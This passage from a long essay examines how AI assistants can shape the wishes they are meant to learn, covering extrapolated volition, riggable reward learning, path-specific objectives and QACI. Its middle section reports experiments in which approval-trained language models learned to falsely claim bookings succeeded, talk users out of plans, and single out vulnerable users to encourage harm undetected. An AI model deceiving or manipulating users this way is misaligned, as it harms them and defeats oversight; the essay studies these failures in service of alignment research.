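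Aims fall in between. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers says that his phone "harbors my desires", because he calls up a memo of his favourite dishes when he orders at a local restaurant. If he lost the memo, he could taste the food again to find out what he liked. Ruth's list includes saving money for the hospice that looked after her father. If she has forgotten this aim, learning more about hospices won't necessarily bring it back, but she may arrive at it again because she still cares about the people who nursed him. If an aim didn't depend on anything else she cares about, it would be lost.

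A standard of judgement is the hardest to correct, because Ruth would use it to assess whatever the AI told her. For example, suppose she scores each job from 0 to 10 for career and for family life, and gives career a weight *w* and family a weight 1 − *w*. She scores the large firm 8 for career and 3 for family, and the small firm 4 and 8. Without the assistant, she would have weighted the two equally, but after years of using it she gives career a weight of 0.7. The large firm then scores higher overall, 6.5 to 5.2.

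Now the AI adds the knowledge that prospects at the large firm are worse than the assistant said, so the firm's career score falls to 7. With a weight of 0.7, the large firm still wins, by 5.8 to 5.2. The new information corrected the score but did not change the weight, and the result depended on the weight, since with equal weights the small firm would have won by 6 to 5.

Self-knowledge might help where facts don't, because the AI could show Ruth how her weighting changed and which conversations changed it. But Fred rejected his plan to kill Steve because he already believed that hatred was no reason to kill. Ruth needs a similar conviction to object to the change, perhaps that nobody else should decide how much her family matters to her. Without one, she may study the whole history and find nothing wrong with it.

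Guingrich and colleagues ask whether some beliefs, such as moral commitments, can't be offloaded even in principle. If they can't, Ruth doesn't keep her views on family duty in the assistant. She has either no views on the subject or only a general commitment to do what the assistant says. The general commitment would be easier to correct, since it probably depends on a belief that the assistant judges well, which is partly a question of fact. Guingrich and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a person lets an AI decide which news sources are reliable and then believes what those sources report, so that one borrowed belief supports many others. Extrapolation could correct all those beliefs at once by checking the sources.

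### Three ways to dilute a will

People who worry that heavy reliance on AI "dilutes" a person's will could mean three different things.

Relying on an assistant could leave a person with fewer settled views. If Ruth has always asked the assistant about fairness within families, she may have no opinion of her own for the AI to extrapolate. This isn't always a loss, since nobody has a settled view about everything, and CEV leaves options open where people haven't decided. But under Yudkowsky's original rules, wishes count for more when people hold them with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. People who relied on an assistant for their opinions would therefore lose influence to people who didn't, including fanatics.

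They could also make extrapolation less predictable. If Ruth's views at 70 depend on which company's assistant she uses, and the AI can't tell which that will be, her volition has a wide spread. In Yudkowsky's scheme, this failure is fairly safe, because the AI doesn't act on what it can't predict. Arbital recommends similar restraint for a person whose preferences among three pizza toppings are circular. The AI could help by working out what the person would ask for after learning about the circle. If that varies wildly with how someone explains it, the AI could let the person choose their own topping.

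Relying on AI can also make people easier to predict. Someone who follows one well-understood model in everything has very little spread in their extrapolated volition, perhaps less than a stubborn person who argues with every source, so a narrow spread is poor evidence of a strong will.

The third possible meaning is that many people share a view only because they got it from the same source. Guingrich and colleagues say such convergence comes from reliance on shared sources, without explicit agreement or deliberation. Views shared this way are more dangerous than missing or unpredictable ones, which would make a cautious AI hesitate, because the AI looks for agreement before it acts.

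### How 40% can look like 70%

Suppose that a yes-or-no question divides people evenly when they think about it for themselves. A share *d* of them adopts one assistant's answer, and the rest split down the middle. The share of people who agree with the assistant is then

*d* + (1 − *d*)/2.

If *d* is 0.4, this is 0.4 + 0.3, or 70%. Of every 70 people who agree, 40 took their answer from the assistant, although 20 of them would have held the same view without it.

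| Share who follow the assistant | Share who agree with it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% |

The AI can't work out how many independent thinkers hold a view from the level of agreement alone. Agreement of 70% could also mean that nobody followed an assistant and 70% reached the same view by themselves. If a share *d* of people followed the assistant and a share *p* of the independent thinkers hold the view, total agreement is *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*, so the AI needs to know *d* to work out *p*. With 70% agreement, *p* is 50% if 40% of people followed the assistant, but 62.5% if 20% did.

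An assistant can also turn a minority view into a majority one. If 40% of people would hold a view on their own, support reaches 50% once a sixth of the population follows an assistant that favours the view. This unrealistically assumes that the followers don't influence anyone else. Tsirtsis and colleagues included this influence when they simulated a social network in which 60% of users let an AI rewrite their posts. Average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and it moved most when people were nearly evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. It also moved further when people were less stubborn.

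The common source doesn't have to start with an opinion of its own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes simulations in which people with opinions drawn from a Reddit debating forum repeatedly interacted with a shared authority that could see what they believed. In one run, their opinions started in two clusters and were extremely concentrated after 200 rounds. Diversity of opinion fell on all four topics. The simulations are much simpler than real life, but they show how a system that learns popular opinions from people and returns them with added authority can produce agreement.

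Some evidence points the other way. Guingrich and colleagues note that an assistant with a memory tends to produce answers that fit its user's earlier beliefs, so one assistant could entrench different views in different people. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion had very little effect on people's opinions of basic income. A *d* of 0.4 is therefore high for a familiar political question. It is more plausible for a question that most people have never considered, such as whether the law should let people edit their own memories, and a very advanced AI would raise many such questions.

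Whether extrapolation would undo the false agreement depends on why people followed the assistant. Suppose that forty people in a group of a hundred follow it and the other sixty split evenly, so that 70% agree. Twenty-five of the forty follow it because it gave them a false fact, and fifteen because they have absorbed its standards. Once the extrapolating AI has corrected the fact, the twenty-five may also split evenly, while the fifteen keep their view. Agreement would then fall to 57.5%. If the assistant had been right about the fact, agreement should rise instead, because extrapolation would teach the same fact to the sixty people who never used the assistant.

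The AI could test this by improving everyone's knowledge and then comparing people who had relied on the assistant with people who hadn't. If both groups now agree, the view probably doesn't depend on the assistant. If the users still agree and the others remain evenly divided, the assistant's influence is a likely explanation. The two groups may also differ in age, religion or wealth, so the comparison isn't conclusive, and it becomes impossible once nearly everybody uses the same assistant.

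The AI would have to make the comparison before the people in its models started to influence one another, because the forty might give up the assistant's view after arguing with the other sixty, or might convert them. Guingrich and colleagues cite research suggesting that a belief can spread through a network even if fewer than half of its members adopt it at first. Yudkowsky allows the AI to leave some social influences out of the models if people would want that. For example, it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television show. People might also want it to leave out the assistant, but those who had absorbed the assistant's standards might not.

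Shaw and Nave's participants were about as confident in a chatbot's wrong answers as in its right ones. An AI extrapolating people's volition therefore may not be able to identify and discount borrowed opinions by how weakly people hold them.

### Climbing from the foothills

Someone asked Yudkowsky whether an AI should follow a few unusually wise people instead of everyone, since they might already have the best goals. He replied that the AI can learn what "wiser" means only by looking at how people themselves judge wisdom. The extrapolation therefore has to climb the mountain of your volition "from the foothills of your current self", rather than start from an ideal and pull you towards it.

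For Ruth, this means the AI can't consult a finished, wiser version of her about whether her present standards are really hers. It has to construct that version from the Ruth who has spent twenty years with the assistant. If reflection would lead her to the same values from any starting point, it may not matter much where she starts. If it could lead her to several different sets of values, the assistant may have changed which set she would reach, and every step of her reasoning could still seem reasonable to her. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there is one grand unifying theory of morality for everyone to find. If there isn't, people have to settle some questions by making a decision.

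He also warned against relying on the extrapolation for those answers. He thought a CEV shouldn't argue with humanity or even display its reasoning, because people ought to invent their own philosophies. If they don't, they may one day ask their volition a question and be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." To extrapolate what Ruth wants, an AI has to model how she would answer. If she would answer only by asking the AI, the model refers back to the AI and contains nothing to extrapolate.

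An assistant that says what its user would want on reflection could create a milder version of this loop. Ruth asks it whether she would want to take the job, it predicts what she would say, and she says it. As long as she sometimes consults reasons of her own, the prediction can be right or wrong. If she stops, only the language model's default leanings would be left to settle the answer. The loop might then give Ruth a clear recommendation to take the job, apparently based on her deepest wishes, whereas Yudkowsky's would end with "I don't know".

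This is a reason to keep making some decisions unaided, even for someone who trusts the assistant completely. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for not deferring to a CEV, saying he needs to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote."

### Whether software belongs in the base

Arbital's reasons for limiting the extrapolation base to people who are now alive concern which beings get a vote. An assistant could enter the base as a voter in its own right, or as part of Ruth, in which case it would add no vote but would change how she uses hers. Arbital discusses neither possibility, so its reasons apply to both only by extension.

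One reason to start with a narrow base is that it is easier to correct. If leaving out other mammals is a mistake, people's extrapolated volitions can bring them in later, whereas including them from the start could make an error permanent. The same reasoning favours leaving AI assistants out as voters. The argument is weaker for parts of a person, because leaving out a part may also remove the wish to restore it. Otto would want his notebook back even if the AI modelled only his brain, but someone whose reasons for valuing an assistant were all stored in the assistant might not ask for it.

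Arbital also warns that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, which people would regret including. Nobody knows what a language model would want if it knew more and thought for longer, or whether it would want anything. People who care about animals can use some of their own influence to protect them, and Ruth could do the same for her assistant. Her attachment to it would then carry some weight without its judgements being treated as hers.

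Worries about making errors permanent or including strange preferences could equally justify extrapolating only the people who contributed to the AI project. Arbital therefore emphasizes fairness and avoiding a fight over who rules the world, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people might accept. A comment under the entry disputes this, since a rich person could propose counting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children could propose counting future generations. Assistants would give people much more to fight about. If each assistant had a vote, a company could run a million extra copies of its own to gain a million votes. If assistants counted as parts of their users, the company would gain no votes, but it could affect the wishes of everyone who used its product. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the starting procedure, and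 he thought even the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

The reasons for including powerless people are harder to apply. Arbital would include young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose the project, partly because they will live in the resulting future and partly because ignoring them would be a rotten way to behave. These reasons support giving Otto a vote, and arguably also reading his notebook so that the vote reflects him accurately. Assistants may be present in the future too, and if one of them could suffer, ignoring its interests would be harder to defend than ignoring a calculator. But that would be a reason to treat the assistant as a separate being with its own interests, not to count its opinions as Ruth's.

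Together, these reasons favour starting the extrapolation from people without their assistants, using the assistants' records as evidence, and letting the extrapolated people decide later what else should count. This rule would suit Otto, who had decades of wishes before he bought a notebook. It would work less well for a girl who has talked to an assistant every day since she was four, because the assistant helped shape her mind, and the AI would not remove that influence by leaving the assistant out of its model of her.

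## An assistant that changes the wishes it is learning

The assistant that has helped to shape a girl's mind since she was four may also have to learn what she wants, and it can change her wishes while learning them. If its designers reward it for satisfying her wishes, it may get more reward by making them easier to satisfy than by serving them as they are.

A hypothetical assistant books holidays for users who are equally likely to want a week at the beach or a walking tour. Beach holidays are easy to arrange, so users who want one and get it give the assistant 10 points. Something usually goes wrong on a walking tour, so users who want one and get it give only 4. Anyone who gets the holiday they didn't want gives 0.

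If the assistant asks users what they want and books it, it averages 7 points, halfway between 10 and 4. It could instead nudge them all towards the beach with sunny photographs and remarks about blisters, then book the beach for everyone. Suppose the nudge always works. If the score depends on what users want after the nudge, the assistant gets 10 every time. If it depends on what they wanted before, half the users get the wrong holiday and the average is 5.

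Nudging therefore scores 3 points higher than asking under one scoring rule and 2 points lower under the other. Because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher, the assistant can learn to nudge without ill will, a concept of manipulation, or a hidden instruction like the one given to the biased writing assistants.

### Learning that the learner can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an AI that learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. The goal is a reward function *R*, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The AI has a history *h* of everything it has done and observed, and a learning process turns each complete history into a probability for each reward function, *P*(*R* | *h*). Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives the expected reward function:

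*e*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*.

The process is unriggable if the AI can't shift this average by choosing how to act. In symbols, the sum

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *π*) *e*(*h*)

must be the same for every policy *π*, meaning every rule for choosing actions, and this must hold from any point in the interaction onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable. The holiday assistant's learning is riggable if the changed wish counts. Asking leads, on average, to an even mix of the two reward functions, while nudging always leads to the one for the beach.

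An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on the environment, *μ*, so that the AI's actions can help it find out what the goal is but can't alter it:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*).

The AI uses its history to work out how likely each environment is, and each environment determines how likely each reward function is. If the user's original wish is the one that counts, the holiday assistant's learning is uninfluenceable, because photographs cannot change what the user wanted yesterday.

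Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1, and adopts the answer as its goal. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that its mother would say banker and its father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can pick its goal by picking a parent. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't improve its odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the goal depends on which one the child asks.

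A riggable process can lead an AI to choose an action that is worse by every goal it might be learning. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the goal turns out to be. A child who knows both answers will still ask her, because 9 points as a banker beat 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her is worse by the banker's standard, which gives 9 instead of 10, and by the doctor's, which gives 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never chooses such an action. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the best policy to choose one.

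They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. Despite this equivalence, an AI with an unriggable learning process may still change its goal to an easier one. Imagine an AI that will play chess after a coin toss decides its colour. Its goal is to win, but before the toss it can press a button that reverses the goal. The process is unriggable because the AI is equally likely to end up rewarded for a White win or a Black win, whether or not it presses the button. It will press the button because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

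In simulations on a small grid, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and deducted 0.1 points for every step. When both parents would have said doctor, the AI avoided them both, so its goal stayed an even mix. It went directly to the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own goal but −0.1 by the correct standard. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It averaged 2.45 points by the mother's standard, while an AI that asked her would have averaged 5.0. Ruth's assistant could similarly avoid questions whose answers would make its work harder, or learn about her from whichever source was most convenient.

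Their remedy is to tie the goal to something the AI can't affect. An AI told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write in the envelope first. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if its goal were instead to maximise what somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on. This remedy leaves people with less control. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to get most of it right in advance.

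### No credit for changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this remedy. They separate out the "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's preferences and political beliefs, where a good outcome is hard to specify and deliberate interference can easily do harm. Designers can reward an AI for its effects on everything else, but should not reward it for outcomes it brings about by changing the delicate parts.

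An ordinary AI chooses the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *Z<sub>a</sub>*), where *U* is its expected total reward and *Z<sub>a</sub>* is the state of the user's preferences after that action. With a path-specific objective, it maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z<sub>ā</sub>*),

where *ā* is a default action. It calculates the reward as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under the default, while the rest of the world responds to what it actually does. If the holiday assistant's default is to ask, nudging scores 5 and asking scores 7, so it asks.

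Designers can estimate *Z<sub>ā</sub>* by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how such preferences usually change, or by assuming the preferences stay as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first method the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the user.

In one of their tests, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river. The AI with the path-specific objective takes the long way because it calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. Applied to wishes, it would lead an assistant that had accidentally turned a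 walker into a beachgoer to book the beach.

A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them. In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific objectives, which remove the incentive, slowed this drift without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the delicate part, here the user's preferences, is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A system that only tried to interest this user would radicalise them, even though it gained nothing from the change.

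Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the designers include a user's holiday preferences but not the user's confidence in their own fitness, the assistant could still benefit from making the remarks about blisters.

### Which version of a person should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the person's changes into the model itself. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>* and the person is in a cognitive state *θ<sub>t</sub>*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action *a<sub>t</sub>* can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can receive different scores from different versions of the person. Designers who want to add up rewards must then choose which version's scores to use. Using the scores of whoever the person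 is at each moment gives

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R<sub>θt</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s<sub>t+1</sub>*).

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would score seeing more of them at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 30 and converting him gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores higher under the formula.

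Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Most of them differ only in whose scores they use, and all of them fail somewhere.

| Objective | Whose wishes score each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converts Bob, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, keeps him one |
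| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out improving on that course, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait that users later resent |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Someone has to choose the right version |
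| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Scoring an assistant by the person's original wishes worked in the holiday example, but it fails in a story that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. According to his original wishes, an AI should push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An AI scored only by a person's original wishes can therefore still change those wishes, and the score then leaves out what the person who has to live with the result wants.

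Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward, because it means judging everything by one idealised set of wishes. This avoids choosing directly between the believing and the unbelieving Bob, but whoever decides how to idealise him faces the same choice.

They also argue that no formula of this kind can be right in every case. Diana, tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. If the numbers are the same, her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but any rule based only on the numbers has to treat them alike.

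The two stories differ in ways the numbers don't reflect. Bob would come to hold false beliefs, whereas Diana on the sofa isn't wrong about anything. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of scoring everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That might well protect Bob, but it wouldn't settle whether tired Diana or energetic Diana should decide.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider ParetoUD too cautious to be useful. They argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They would have an AI improve a person's well-being within limits on how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs and how much conflict it may create between short-term wants and lasting values. The person must also endorse what happened, according to the preferences they hold at the end. Bob the believer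 would easily pass that last test, so the proposal depends mainly on the limits on influence, which Kanwal and Tran sketch but do not develop into a finished method.

### Language models trained on approval

The problem can appear even when an AI has no explicit model of wishes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the responses with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

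In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say it had made the booking. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the booking model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Because it couldn't book the trip, it was now changing the user's wish to go, much as the holiday assistant does.

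When only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent this, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

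The experiments used small models that are now well out of date, with language models playing the users. In one setting, the researchers also assumed that users would enjoy the harmful things the model encouraged, an assumption they admit is unrealistic. The results therefore show what such training can produce, but not how often this happens in products. The incentive does exist outside simulations, though, since real users gave more thumbs up than average to the kinds of conversation with Claude that could disempower them.

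*MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that would remove part of the incentive to nudge the user. The AI optimises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. If the holiday assistant nudges the user today and books tomorrow, the 10 points for the booking no longer reinforce the nudge, which is rewarded only if the overseer approves of it. A nudge can still succeed if it earns points in the same step or if the overseer fails to recognise it. If the overseer is the user, the assistant may also be able to influence the approval.

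More recent tests of stronger models suggest that a reassuring result on one task doesn't carry over to others. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to work as autonomous agents. They varied whether the instructions required honesty or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was. Rankings of the models by how often they manipulated had an average correlation of 0.055 between environments, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Instructions and binding incentives mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do, and difficulty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact.

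*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's use of manipulative methods separately from its effects on people's beliefs and behaviour, because either can occur without the other. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The distinction also matters for path-specific objectives, which remove a reason to manipulate but don't guarantee that people's wishes stay the same.

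### When an assistant ought to change someone's mind

A good travel agent would tell a customer that their chosen walking tour crosses a closed mountain pass, which may change what the customer wants. An assistant that could never change a person's wishes would be useless for teaching, and relying on its advice would sometimes be dangerous.

Suppose a quarter of all users want the walking tour only because they wrongly believe the beach is closed. They make up half of the users who want the tour, and they would switch to the beach if the assistant told everyone the truth. The table gives the average score for three ways of behaving under three scoring rules. The last rule uses what each user would originally have wanted if they had known the facts.

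| Behaviour | Changed wish counts | Original wish counts | Corrected original wish counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Inform, then ask | 8.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Nudge everyone to the beach | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Scoring by the original wish stops the nudging, but it also penalises the assistant for telling users the truth. Only the third rule, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of volition, favours informing people, and it requires the AI to know which users were mistaken. Nudging everyone also scores better under this rule than just asking, because it happens to lead the misinformed users to the right outcome, so an assistant that couldn't inform people could still score higher by manipulating them.

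Teaching often changes what people care about as well as what they believe. Someone who takes a friend's advice and goes on a walking tour may come back caring about birds, and correcting an earlier mistake doesn't explain the new interest. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies how people's moral preferences shift over time, argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and may ignore others, but must understand what caused a change to tell which kind it is. For example, a later answer deserves more weight if the person reached it by thinking through all the information than if they had stopped paying attention to some of it.

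*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) attributes the difference to the method of persuasion. Rhetoric aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, which tends to weaken people's ownership of their views. The paper instead proposes Socratic philosophical inquiry, which it regards as the only general model for changing someone's view while preserving their autonomy.

This suggests a test that combines well with path-specific objectives, though neither work proposes it. A teacher whose pay is the same whichever conclusion the pupil reaches has no reason to prefer one, and designers could reward an assistant in the same way. They would still need to reward it for accuracy and for presenting the best case on each side, or it would have no reason to teach. But even a disinterested teacher chooses which questions to raise, and the writers who worked with a biased assistant wrote more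 about the topics it suggested.

### What the AI takes as the original wish

All these methods compare what the AI does with something it hasn't affected, but they require different information about the person. The envelope method requires knowing what the person would have said if nobody had switched the AI on. A path-specific objective requires a forecast of how their preferences would have developed under the default. The model by Carroll and colleagues requires the reward function of every version of the person that the AI could bring about, and an account of how each version turns into the others. They suggest learning this from a large and varied group of people, which assumes that different people can pass through the same cognitive states. ParetoUD requires knowing what every version would say about every policy, though it doesn't require identifying an original wish.

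For some questions there may be no original wish to find. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research in which people formed preferences while answering, so their choices varied with the wording. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour and assumes that people judge in a particular way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) deliberately reworded the question to bring people's answers closer to that assumption. One wording made the system learn the intended goal more reliably, while another helped only when there was plenty of data. So even the holiday assistant that asks can influence the wish it is learning, although a well-chosen question can bring its estimate closer to what the user cares about.

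None of these methods requires the original wish to be free of other influences. If Ruth's old assistant taught her to put career before family, a new AI that estimates what she would have wanted without *its own* influence will conclude that she puts career first. The new AI's learning may still be uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the definition concerns only what the learner itself can change. A path-specific objective has the same gap. If Ruth would have used a rival company's product by default, the forecast of her preferences includes the effects of that product's nudges.

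The gap is wider when a company replaces its own product. Suppose it releases a new holiday assistant every year and treats users' wishes at the start of that year as the original ones. No version gains by changing a wish, but as a side effect each one leads a fifth of the users who still want a walking tour to prefer the beach. After five versions, the share of users who want a walking tour has fallen from 50% to about 16%, and an assistant that just asks and books averages about 9 points instead of 7. Every version would pass an inspection, even though together they had made the company's customers much easier to please.

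*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives become part of its users' preferences through long interaction. The holiday example suggests that this could happen without any single system having that objective. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* offers some evidence of such a loop. It reports that in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. A new version can also attract different users or tasks, so the timing alone doesn't prove that anybody's views changed.

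The company could detect the drift by keeping the first year's wishes as the standard, but then it would ignore everything its customers had learned since, including their reasons for giving up walking. For the girl who started at four, the first year's record would contain a four-year-old's wishes. Even ParetoUD might not protect her, because it gives a veto to every version of her that the AI could still bring about, and the AI can no longer bring about a version who grew up without an assistant.

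## Proposals that locate a person's will before the AI's influence

The AI's own influence has been a problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) from the start. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check whether anything people do now threatens a part of the future that they will come to value, but the AI's decisions would be among the main forces shaping that future. In 2004 he was still working out how to order the calculation so that it wouldn't become "an infinite recursion".

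Suppose the AI will let people edit their own memories only if they wouldn't regret it in fifty years. If it allows editing, people will erase whatever makes them uneasy, and in fifty years nobody will mind. If it forbids editing, people may go on finding the idea horrifying. Either decision produces the judgements that support it. Other questions may have no stable answer, as in Yudkowsky's example of someone who wants a banana only when there isn't one.

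Three later proposals are intended to break this loop by consulting people as they were before the AI could affect them. In each, the goal is to make the AI's learning uninfluenceable, as Armstrong and colleagues define the term.

### A person thinking in isolation

Indirect normativity is the philosopher Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what is good instead of a description of it. The AI researcher Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into an exact definition of a goal. In outline, it works like this:

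1. Someone records what one person in a closed-off setting perceives and how that person responds.
2. The simplest mathematical model that fits the whole record stands in for the person.
3. The designers specify a favourable setting in which the modelled person could think for a very long time, with a computer to help.
4. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the modelled person would settle on, meaning a rule that gives every possible world a score.

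Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility *U*(*w*) of a world *w* as how good a person would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection. It says the AI should choose the action that maximises the expected value of *U*(*w*). The AI's actions can change *w* without changing *U*.

The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2<sup>100</sup>, which is easy to define but very hard to work out. The comparison also shows why the AI's outputs don't count as the person's. An AI's estimate of the number of primes, whether good or bad, doesn't change that number. Likewise, if the AI covered the real world in advertisements, the modelled person would reach the same conclusion, because their imaginary setting would be unchanged.

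Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the definition contains moral choices that look technical. Somebody has to decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what it is like may be part of why people care about others who suffer. Each of these choices could change the result over centuries of imagined reflection. The post allows that the modelled person's views might eventually settle whatever the designers choose, but argues that this is too uncertain to bet the future on.

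Christiano later answered the forum question *What is paul-boxing?*, which used a nickname for his proposal. He said that the closed-off setting had never really been necessary and that other methods had mostly replaced it. He thought the more important idea was to extrapolate by finding out what a person would actually do in a favourable environment. He also rejected the objection that minds are too fragile to model, arguing that if a small error in a model soon leads to bad predictions, observing the person will quickly rule that model out.

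In the same reply, he advises against defining values directly through a model of a mind. He would use the model only to support a looser instruction, such as doing whatever people want and asking them when the time comes. If the AI asks real people, though, it can again influence the answers it is supposed to follow. Christiano allows for asking people in a hypothetical simulation, which would avoid this problem as long as the AI doesn't choose what the simulated people see.

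### One day and a different question

Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, needs only one real day of somebody's life. Suppose that Ruth, the bookkeeper, is the user.

1. At first, the AI can only generate a long file of random text and send it to Ruth's computer. This file is the "question".
2. Ruth reads the file, thinks for a day and sends back a file of her own, the "answer".
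3. The rest of the AI's program then starts. Its goal depends on what Ruth would have answered if the first file had contained something else.

For example, the AI could work out what she would have written if the file had contained a request for a utility function that represents human values. It then works out what she would have written on the same day if the file had contained her first attempt and a request to improve it, and repeats this with each new answer until she writes that she has finished. The final answer has to be in formal mathematics so that the AI doesn't have to interpret ordinary language.

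The AI's only message to the real Ruth is random, so it can't contain an argument. By the time the AI has a goal, the day is over, and it gains nothing by influencing her afterwards. Predicting her answers wrongly wouldn't help it either, because its goal depends on what she would actually have written, whatever it predicts. It can use a detailed simulation of her or a rough guess, depending on how accurately it can model her.

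The AI has to find the question in the world before replacing it. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a function that splits a world into one piece of data and everything else, so that a different piece of data can go in the same place. The AI then has to find the new answer in the changed world the same way it finds the real answer in the real one. In most other worlds the function would return "garbage", but the hope is that it works often enough for a signal to stand out. Finding the question is hard because the same file can exist as a magnetic pattern on a disk, letters on a screen and a backup in another building. If the function picked out the backup, changing it would not change what Ruth read.

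The research group Orthogonal lists this as the "blob location problem" in *the QACI alignment plan*, an index of its work on the proposal. The index also lists work that treats QACI as a way to implement CEV. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson give a mathematical version that they believe fills in most of the critical details.

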